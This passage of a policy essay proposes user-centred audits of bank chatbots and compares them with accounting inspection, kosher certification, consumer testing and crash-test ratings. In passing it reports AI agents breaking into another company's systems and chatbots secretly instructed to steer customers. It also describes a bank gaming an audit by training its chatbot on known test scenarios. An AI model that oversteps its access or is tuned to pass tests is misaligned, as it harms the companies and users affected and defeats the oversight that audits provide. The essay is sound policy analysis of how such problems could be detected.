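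It also matters who inspects the auditors. American accounting firms used to review each other's work, before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting those that audit public companies. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* tested whether either system's reports could be used to tell good auditors from bad ones, based on measures such as how often clients had to correct their accounts. The study found that the board's reports could be used this way, but found no evidence that the firms' reviews of each other could.

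A public inspector may become lenient too. In August 2026 the board reported serious faults in 8% of the audits it had inspected at the four largest firms, down from 20% a year earlier. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) doubts that the firms improved so quickly, since the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. The SEC, which oversees the board, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The post concedes that its suspicion is speculative, and outsiders can't confirm or rule it out because the law keeps discussions between inspectors and firms secret.

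Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. It would discourage auditors from reporting false findings or skipping work, but it wouldn't change what clients ask them to examine.

### Why kosher certification works

Kosher certification is the best example of a client-paid system that consumers can trust. Food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products as meeting Jewish dietary law. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton describes how this system grew out of a market full of fraud. By one official estimate from the 1920s, about 40% of the meat sold as kosher in New York City was not.

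Lytton gives much of the credit to a core of observant consumers. They can't taste whether a biscuit contains a forbidden fat, but they know the rules, recognise the agencies' symbols, ask their rabbis which ones to trust and report anything suspicious. Most buyers of kosher products don't do this, but they benefit from those who do.

An agency that certifies a biscuit factory can't inspect every supplier of oil and flavourings, so it also has to rely on other agencies' certificates for those ingredients. If one of those agencies is careless, the biscuits may not be kosher, which would hurt the first agency's reputation. The first agency has a reason, then, to investigate the other and reject its certificates if necessary. Accounting firms that reviewed each other had much less to lose from missing a fault, which may explain why their reviews were so uninformative.

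Two other features help. Many inspectors share the consumers' beliefs, so they regard a false certificate as a religious wrong as well as a professional one. Although agencies disagree about details, the criteria come from religious law, so clients can't write them to suit themselves.

The system still fails sometimes. In 2006 customers in Monsey, New York, learned that a trusted shop had been selling repackaged non-kosher chicken. Lytton's evidence is mostly historical records and interviews, and nobody has measured the error rate the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

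AI products have a similar supply chain, in which the bank relies on assurance about the vendor, and the vendor relies on assurance about the laboratory's model. If the bank's auditor had to answer for mistakes in the earlier reports, it would have a reason to check them. But chatbots have no equivalent of the observant consumer, because few borrowers know what a chatbot should tell them about an extension and no agreed code sets it out.

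### Tests that subscribers pay for

Consumer organisations such as Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? in Britain and Stiftung Warentest in Germany get much of their income from people who read their test results. They choose which products to test and what to test them for, and they don't need the manufacturer's permission to publish. The German government founded Stiftung Warentest in 1964 and has supported it with public money, partly so that it could do without advertising.

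In November 2025 Which? published a test of six AI tools. Its researchers asked each tool 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and its experts marked the answers for accuracy, clarity, usefulness, relevance and ethical responsibility. According to TechRound, the scores ranged from 71% for Perplexity to 55% for Meta AI. ChatGPT, the most widely used of the six, came second from bottom with 64%.

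In a separate test closer to the debtor's problem, Which? asked the free versions of five tools 15 personal finance questions, including some about debt. Honesty was one of five scoring criteria, each worth 20 marks.

These tests use questions a customer would ask, and anyone can read the main results, but the tests are small. A tool that made no dangerous mistake in 40 answers could still make one in about 7% of similar answers. In the larger test, the top four scores were within three points of each other, so their order means little. Because the tests use separate questions rather than conversations, they also can't show whether a chatbot gives in to a user who argues or presses one who hesitates.

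The tests cover only systems that any member of the public can use, which includes ChatGPT but not the bank's chatbot. They are also hard to fund, because people who read the results in a newspaper have less reason to subscribe. If a large test cost £200,000, paying for it would take a year's fees from about 4,000 members at £49 each. Someone who can't pay her car loan is unlikely to subscribe.

Testers without a contract can also make mistakes that a company would have corrected. In 2013 Stiftung Warentest gave a Ritter Sport chocolate its worst grade because it believed a flavouring labelled as natural was artificial. The manufacturer sued, and a Munich court barred the claim because the test hadn't proved it. Showing companies the factual findings before publication would prevent some of these errors, but the tester should keep control of the conclusions.

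### Tests that insurers pay for

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings. Insurers benefit because safer cars lead to smaller claims. The institute doesn't need manufacturers' consent to buy the cars.

In 2012 the IIHS introduced a harder test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two grades. Manufacturers responded by strengthening their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well. Some manufacturers had evidently improved the tested side more than the other. The IIHS then began rating the passenger side as well.

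AI developers might fix only the faults that a published test measures, so an insurer-funded tester would have to keep changing its tests. The tester would also need a reason to care about users. Car insurers have a reason to care about safety because they pay for injuries, but an insurer that covers a bank's chatbot pays only for harms that lead to claims. The insurance behind AIUC-1 has the same weakness.

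### Public bodies and philanthropy

Governments can fund testing directly, so that testers don't need developers' fees, though their budgets then depend on politicians. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it far larger than METR or Apollo Research.

Government institutes have so far mostly tested for threats to national security, and their reports on particular models are often brief or secret. The British institute publishes more than most. Public funding doesn't require either limit. The American government has run a crash-test programme for car buyers since the late 1970s, and a government could publish ratings of chatbots' honesty in the same way. But it would need a legal power to demand access to the bank's chatbot in order to test it properly.

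Philanthropy pays for much of the remaining outside scrutiny. Donors can fund work that no customer would buy, but they also decide which risks get attention. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a chatbot benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact's work suggests that charitable testing need not be limited to catastrophic risks.

Donors' money may depend on the AI industry even when no developer gives it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, uses the example of Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood's funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An evaluator that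 published a damaging finding just before a listing could therefore reduce its future donors' wealth. This link is much weaker than an auditor's tie to a client, because no single donor decides whether the developer hires the evaluator again next year. But disclosure rules that cover only direct payments would not reveal it.

### Common Sense Media and OpenAI

Common Sense Media rates films, games and now AI products for parents, so it should be loyal to families. Its dealings with OpenAI show that an organization serving users can also develop conflicts of interest.

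Common Sense Media (2024) announced a partnership with OpenAI that included using its own ratings to choose family-friendly products for OpenAI's online store. It rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 (Common Sense Media, 2025). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that three months later the two organisations merged their rival ballot measures on children's safety, although OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a bill that Common Sense Media sponsored the year before.

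According to an article on MEXC, OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on its joint campaign with Common Sense Media, and the joint text left out a clause from Common Sense Media's own version that would have let families sue. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, and argued that the measure's purpose was to protect OpenAI.

In one respect, though, the joint text was stronger than the law California passed. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have directed the attorney general to require auditors "to test actual system outputs using controlled test accounts", which the enacted law does not do.

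In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products, with crash-test ratings as its model. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The foundation is legally separate from OpenAI's business, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of OpenAI. The institute says it has sole control of its standards and results, and it bars funders' current employees from its advisory board.

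Five months later, the Youth AI Safety Institute published a report on a product from OpenAI, one of its funders. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August with promises of stronger protection. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) used more than 4,000 prompts and repeated the same tests before and after the launch. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product.

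After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account, and no parent account received an alert. Parent accounts received alerts only when the linked account had weeks of such conversations. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026).

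The rating is good evidence that OpenAI's money didn't buy leniency in this case. It doesn't show whether funding affects closer calls, such as the "moderate risk" rating for Anthropic's Claude that Tech Policy Press mentions. Advocacy could also make ratings harsher. Common Sense Media's founder told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, "We rate, educate, and advocate", and an alarming rating helps a group campaigning for new laws. The institute's best protection against both suspicions is to publish its prompts and scoring so that others can repeat the tests.

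The report also shows a limit of testing without inside access. The institute inferred from its accounts that alerts depend on a teenager's history, but it would need OpenAI's records to confirm how the system decides.

### Protection for outside researchers

Researchers can test a chatbot without being appointed, but companies' terms of service often forbid the methods they need, such as creating fake accounts or trying to provoke harmful replies. A company can close the researchers' accounts or threaten to sue. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and suggested that its privacy settlement with the FTC required this. Samuel Levine, who was then at the FTC and now enforces New York City's hiring law, wrote to Facebook that the claim was inaccurate.

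In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The company would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair appeal (a technical safe harbour). Brundage and colleagues support such protections for researchers who follow established good practice, and note that some tests would be worthless if the company gave the tester special treatment.

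Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have required companies to accept reports of risks to children from parents, teachers, researchers and campaign groups. This duty would cost companies little, but a company could meet it by setting up an inbox that nobody reads. In software security, researchers commonly give a company a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. The same practice would suit faults such as a chatbot hiding the cost of an extension, since publishing them wouldn't help an attacker.

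A safe harbour permits testing but doesn't fund it, and the SEC's failed attempt to encourage unsolicited ratings suggests that permission alone won't produce many tests. Academics also tend to study what they can publish, so they are more likely to look for new findings about famous models than to check a bank's chatbot every year.

### Findings, scope and publication

The table compares the arrangements on the three ways an audit can fail the user: a false finding, the wrong scope or a withheld result.

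| Arrangement | Access | Honest findings | The user's questions | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and assigned auditor | Deep, if the law grants it | Likely, if someone repeats some tests | Only if the regulator asks them | Only if the law requires it |
| Inspection of auditors | The auditors' files | More likely | No | Ratings of auditors, not of products |
| Kosher-style certification | Deep, by contract | Likely, if consumers are alert | Yes, where an outside code sets the rules | The symbol, but not the inspection report |
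| Subscribers | What a customer can open | Likely | Mostly | Yes, though some detail is for members |
| Insurers | What they can buy or demand | Likely | Only about harms that cost insurers money | Yes at the IIHS, but not necessarily elsewhere |
| Public testers | By invitation or legal power | Likely, unless politicians interfere | Rarely so far | Partly |
| Philanthropy | By invitation, or as a customer | Likely, with some indirect conflicts | If donors care about them | Often, subject to any access agreement |
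| Researchers with a safe harbour | What a customer can open | Likely | Sometimes | Usually |

Subscriber-funded testing comes closest to solving all three problems, but the testers can't see a chatbot's instructions or its records of real conversations. Testers with independent funding often have less access as a result. The IIHS can learn most of what it needs by buying a car and crashing it, but a tester who opens a chatbot account sees only the replies that one customer would get.

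In the debtor's case, that may be enough to establish the main fault, because a tester can see whether the chatbot mentions the extra interest. Finding out how many borrowers the omission affected, or whether the bank intended it, would require the bank's own records.

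## How an audit could be made to answer to the user

A borrower who is behind on her car loan could look to compliance products, outside audits or consumer protection law, but each lacks something she needs.

| | Enterprise compliance products | Outside audit markets | Consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The vendor | Usually the audited company, though taxpayers or donors fund some evaluators | Taxpayers, or a customer who sues |
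| Who appoints the auditor | The vendor | Usually the audited company | Nobody. An agency or a customer decides what to pursue |
| What is in scope | Security, data and procedures, with some tests of replies | Catastrophic risks and, in some places, hiring bias or children's safety | Deception and unfairness |
| Who sees the result | The vendor and the bank | The company, sometimes officials, and the public in summary | Usually the public, once there is a case |
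| Who can act on it | The bank, by refusing to sign | The company, and officials in some cases | Agencies, courts and often the customer |

Compliance auditors see the vendor's records before anyone is harmed, but they don't ask the borrower's questions. Consumer law covers those questions, but usually only after she has lost money and someone has noticed. In an audit that answered to her, people with an auditor's access would ask the live chatbot her questions before anyone was harmed, and someone would have to act on the answers.

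No existing scheme does all of this. The design below combines methods that have worked in other industries with proposals that nobody has tested on a bank's chatbot. The panel sizes, deadlines and thresholds are new and only illustrative.

### Who sets the questions

An auditor can miss a serious fault because nobody asked about it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from face recognition. NIST, the US standards institute, regularly tested vendors' software but for years didn't compare its accuracy across demographic groups. It therefore missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Outside researchers had drawn attention to the problem.

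A panel of nine would set the audit's questions: five borrowers who have recently fallen behind on a loan, two debt advisers, a clinician who works with people in crisis, and a consumer lawyer. A regulator would choose the borrowers at random from volunteers. The bank could comment but not vote.

Research gives this idea some support. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), people with no auditing experience identified concrete harms after researchers gave them a structured list of possible harms and guided questions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites findings that ordinary users notice failures that experts miss, especially those that appear only in particular situations. But *Queering the Audits* used hypothetical scenarios, and it calls for larger trials on real products. *WeAudit* (2025) also warns that power is unequal between user auditors and companies, and that it is difficult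 to keep a diverse group involved. The regulator should therefore pay the panel and require the bank to reply to the panel in writing.

The main alternative is to let a consumer organisation write the questions, which would be quicker. One already has. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles for financial AI products, with criteria that a tester can check. It covers most of what worries the borrower:

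- *Transparency and Accountability* calls for a product to disclose material risks unprompted, offer at least one alternative, and avoid flattering users about their decisions.
- *Honesty and Non-Manipulation* rules out using a customer's financial anxiety to increase sales pressure.
- *Principle 5* calls for a stronger response as a customer shows more urgency or distress.

Consumer Reports consulted academics, regulators, non-profits and financial firms, but its announcement doesn't mention borrowers. The panel would therefore start from this standard and change it where the borrowers' experience differs.

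### How loyal the chatbot should be

The panel would also have to decide how far the bank's chatbot must put the customer first. In law, an agent owes loyalty to the person they act for, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes as a duty to act for that person's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. *Duty of Loyalty*, another part of the Consumer Reports standard, would hold financial AI to a similar duty. If a company can't remove a conflict of interest, its product should default to the option better for the customer's finances.

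Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy AI agents, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties, limit their use of customers' data, and get consent before an agent took certain high-stakes actions. They could not steer users towards their own products against the users' interests. A draft federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, would similarly ban agents that benefit their provider at the user's expense.

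However, Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the duty only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated to it. A chatbot that arranges a loan extension on the borrower's behalf might qualify, but one that only explains the bank's options probably wouldn't. This limit is reasonable because a lender isn't its borrower's trustee, and full loyalty might require the bank's chatbot to send the borrower to a cheaper lender.

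The panel could ask less of a chatbot that only explains. Such a chatbot would have to state the cost of each option, mention every programme she might qualify for, and never use her money troubles to push her into a decision. The panel would require full loyalty only when the chatbot acts for her. Some consumer advocates will find this compromise too weak.

Companies seem unlikely to accept even this duty voluntarily. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found none that expressly accepted a duty of loyalty.

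### When users disagree

A serious objection to user-centred audits is that users want different things. One borrower may welcome a reminder that a payment is due today, while another may feel bullied by it. If nine people impose their tastes on a million customers, the audit could make the chatbot worse.

The panel should therefore count something as a failure only if at least seven members agree that it is wrong and trained scorers can recognise it consistently, with a kappa of 0.7 or more on trial transcripts. In Jiang and colleagues' study, pushing the company's option would have met the second condition, but exploiting the customer's situation would have narrowly missed it, so the panel would need to tighten that definition. The auditor could still describe matters of taste, such as how warm the chatbot sounds, without setting a pass mark.

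Narrow questions also help. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether a system breaks a specific legal rule rather than whether it is biased. They cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

### Who draws the auditor

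The regulator would randomly assign each bank an accredited auditor and pay the auditor a flat fee from a pool that banks pay into. A second auditor would repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests. This copies the main parts of the Gujarat reform, which has the strongest evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from pollution audits. Raji and colleagues also favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or having a central fund pay it.

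It would be simpler to let the bank choose from a register, as California will, and the bank could find an auditor that already knows its systems. But the auditor would again fear losing the client. If the regulator draws the auditor instead, the same one could stay for three years before the next draw, which would keep some of the benefit of familiarity. Raji and colleagues report mixed evidence on rotation, since auditors who stay longer understand a company better but may become more lenient.

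US bank regulators would need a new mandate to run the scheme. In *Test AI, Against What?*, Delicia Hand of Consumer Reports points out that the regulators' April 2026 guidance on risks from models excludes generative AI. The guidance also defines those risks as harm to the bank.

### What the auditor can see

The auditor would start with the live product, without warning the bank. Consumer Reports already tests financial apps this way. According to Hand, its testers open accounts, deposit money and read the app's messages when something goes wrong. Nobody at the company being tested knows which accounts are theirs. Surprise matters outside AI too. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

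After these tests, the auditor would get three things from the bank.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a company can secretly instruct an agent to favour certain sellers even when they cost more. Jiang and colleagues found that such instructions are hard to infer from the agent's replies, but anyone shown them can read them in a few minutes.

In one study cited by Raji and colleagues, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did in later inspections, so an auditor should use complaints as leads. But people in poorer areas tend to complain less about problems such as bad streets, so the auditor should never treat a lack of complaints as a good result.

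The auditor would write a query about real customer conversations, and the bank's computers would return totals without names or transcripts. For example, the auditor could ask how many customers took an extension after using the chatbot, and in how many of those conversations the chatbot mentioned the added interest. The bank would withhold totals for groups of fewer than 20 people. The auditor could check for missing records by looking for its own test conversations.

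The alternative is to rely only on ordinary accounts, which would avoid arguments over access but leave the number of misled customers unknown.

Banks and vendors will object that this exposes trade secrets. Raji and colleagues answer that every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some confidential information. NIST, for instance, tests face recognition software through an interface, so vendors don't have to hand over their models. The bank's auditor wouldn't need the laboratory's model either, and could read the instructions on the bank's premises. If the secret is an instruction not to mention the hardship programme, the bank has no good reason to keep it from an auditor.

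### What the customer reads

Raji and colleagues propose a registry of audit results, with summaries available to the public or to people whose requests are approved. The bank's auditor would file its full report there. Officials would see all of it, and the public would see a version without private data or the wording of secret tests. The bank could correct factual errors but couldn't approve the text.

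Few borrowers will search a registry, so the bank would also have to show a short notice in the chat window when a customer asks about a late payment. For example:

> In 1,000 test conversations in March, this assistant left out the added interest 40 times. You can ask for the total cost of each option and whether you qualify for the hardship programme.

The second sentence may be more useful than the first, because she can't easily change lenders in the middle of a loan but can ask a better question.

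A letter grade would be shorter, but Raji and colleagues cite a study of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions, which found that the grades were inflated and inconsistent and that grading took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

Even a good notice would protect only some customers. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, warnings and labels barely reduced the effect of a persuasive chatbot. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure in general helps only people who have an alternative and the time and skill to evaluate what is disclosed. A bad audit result must therefore have consequences that don't depend on customers acting on it.

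### What a bad result triggers

If the chatbot leaves out the interest in 40 of 1,000 independent conversations, the true failure rate is probably between about 3% and 5%. If the regulator's limit were 1%, the whole range would be above it, so the bank would have 30 days to fix the chatbot and pass a new test. Until then, the chatbot would have to send staff any questions about late payments. If it clearly mishandled even one conversation with a simulated suicidal customer, the bank would immediately have to start sending such conversations to a person.

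Relying on publication alone, as New York City's hiring law does, would let the bank publish a bad result and change nothing. The regulator should give the orders rather than the auditor, because the regulator has legal authority and the bank can appeal its decisions.

The registry should publish a fault at once and add the date of the repair later. The regulator could instead keep the fault private if the bank fixes it quickly, as the US board that inspects financial auditors does when an audit firm corrects certain defects within 12 months. This encourages repairs, but customers who lost money in the meantime might never learn of the fault.

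### Complaints, compensation and the case for liability alone

A customer should be able to complain from the chat window, get an answer from a person within ten working days, and take the complaint to the regulator if she disagrees with the answer. The bank should also report serious incidents without waiting for a complaint. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a similar reporting duty for consumer-facing agents, with shorter deadlines for more serious harm.

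Compensation is harder because it is often impossible to tell whom the chatbot misled. In the earlier example, 500 customers took an extension without hearing about its $300 cost, though 400 of them would have taken it anyway. If the bank refunded everyone, it would pay $150,000 for an omission that earned it $30,000.

The bank could instead write to all 500 customers, explain the cost and let them switch to any other arrangement they qualified for at the time, without extra interest. Customers who needed the extension would mostly keep it, and those who would have preferred the hardship programme could switch to it. If it were too late to switch, the bank could pay each customer $60, or $30,000 in total. That would take away the bank's gain, but punishing the bank would take a fine as well. This remedy is new, and it would sometimes pay people who lost nothing.

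Some critics would drop the audit and rely on liability alone. If banks had to pay for all the harm their chatbots caused, they would have a strong reason to test the chatbots, and regulators would not need to define good conduct. This argument is strong when victims notice the harm, as with a data leak, but much weaker for steering, because users rarely notice it or lose enough to sue, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out.

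An audit could make liability more effective by showing customers and prosecutors that they have grounds for legal action. A favourable audit should therefore give the bank no immunity.

### When the chatbot changes

A finding would apply only to the version the auditor tested. The bank would report every change to the model, the instructions or the loan information the chatbot uses, and the auditor would rerun its automated tests within a week. If the bank failed to report a change, the result would lapse and the notice would have to show that nobody had tested the current version. The auditor would also run a small test every week, since a laboratory can change a model without telling the bank.

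Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix of periodic audits, reviews after major changes and automated monitoring for AI developers. California's Adam's Law lets the operator decide whether a change calls for an extra audit. This discretion saves money, but automated tests are cheap enough to run after every change.

### A rough cost

The estimate below is for one large bank's first year. It assumes that an auditor costs $1,200 a day, a simulated conversation costs ten cents, and the chatbot changes every two weeks. The prices are not based on quotes from auditors.

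| Work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| User panel | 9 people for 5 days at $400 a day | $18,000 |
| Writing and piloting scenarios | 30 auditor days | $36,000 |
| Simulated customers | 10 kinds of customer, 1,000 conversations each | $1,000 |
| Human checks of scoring | 500 transcripts, 5 minutes each, at $100 an hour | $4,200 |
| Recruited borrowers | 60 people at $150 each | $9,000 |
| Instructions, complaints and usage data | 20 auditor days | $24,000 |
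| Tests after updates | 26 updates, with 3,000 conversations and half an auditor day each | $23,400 |
| Report and corrections | 10 auditor days | $12,000 |
| Repeat tests and administration | 20% of the above | $25,500 |
| **Total** | | **About $153,000** |

The estimate leaves out the bank's own staff time and any repairs. Doubling the auditor's daily rate would raise the total to about $258,000, but doubling the number of simulated conversations in the main test would add only about $1,200.

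For a bank with a million chatbot conversations a year, a $153,000 audit works out to about 15 cents per conversation. The same amount is the extra interest that 510 customers would pay on their extensions at $300 each. According to Hand, Consumer Reports spends more than $30 million a year buying the products it tests and sending out shoppers. That would pay for nearly 200 of these audits.

The cost is a problem for small lenders. A credit union with 20,000 chatbot conversations a year would pay more than $7 per conversation. California addresses this by exempting smaller operators from its chatbot audits until 2032, but borrowers at a credit union need to know the cost of an extension as much as borrowers at a big bank do.

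Small lenders that use the same vendor could share an audit instead. If 50 credit unions split the $153,000, and each also paid for five auditor days and 3,000 conversations to check its own version, each would pay about $10,600 in total. Sharing would work less well for a lender that had built its own unusual chatbot.

### Four ways to defeat the audit

**The bank narrows the scope.** It might move loan extensions from the chatbot to an automated form that the audit doesn't cover, much as New York employers can avoid an audit by giving a score less weight. To prevent this, the panel should define the scope by what the customer is trying to do, such as dealing with a missed payment, and include every automated tool the bank offers for it. The bank could also tell the chatbot to refuse all questions about late payments. The chatbot would then never mislead anyone, so the auditor must count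 a refusal as a failure unless the chatbot promptly connects the customer to a person. The audit can't stop a lobbyist from persuading legislators to narrow the law itself.

**The auditor wants consulting work.** A random draw stops the bank from dismissing its auditor, but the bank can still offer the audit firm a lucrative contract the following year. In the model of the auditor's choice, that offer restores the expected loss from honesty, *d* × *V*. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that financial auditors produced worse audits when clients were willing to buy other services from them later, and that car-testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that failed emissions standards. One study of expert reports for takeover targets found no such effect on quality.

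AB 1405, California's law on auditors, doesn't expressly ban consulting after an audit. It also requires auditors to suggest fixes where appropriate, which could easily lead to an offer to make them. The regulator should ban audit firms from selling anything else to the bank, its vendor or the laboratory for two years before and after an audit. The ban might exclude most large accounting firms, since many of them also advise banks. If too few auditors remained, the regulator would have to employ its own testers.

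**The bank could game the score** by training the chatbot on the published scenarios until it passed them all. Secret scenarios and ordinary accounts make this harder, and Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect their criteria from gaming. The counts from real conversations provide another check. If the chatbot mentions the interest in 99% of tests but in only 70% of real conversations about extensions, either the tests are unrealistic or the bank has prepared for them. The auditor should publish both figures.

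**The result falsely reassures customers.** Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate" under a method it attributed to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The claim did not address legal and ethical complaints about how Clearview had collected people's photographs. The bank could similarly advertise a good result on loan extensions as proof that its chatbot gives good advice on everything.

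The regulator should therefore forbid the bank to use the result in advertising or display it as a badge. The notice would appear only when a customer raised a subject the auditor had tested. Some people would still think the audit covered more than it did, so the auditor should show the notice to 200 customers beforehand and ask what they think was checked. If more than 20 believed the auditor had checked something it hadn't, such as the chatbot's advice on investments, the auditor would have to rewrite the notice and test it again.
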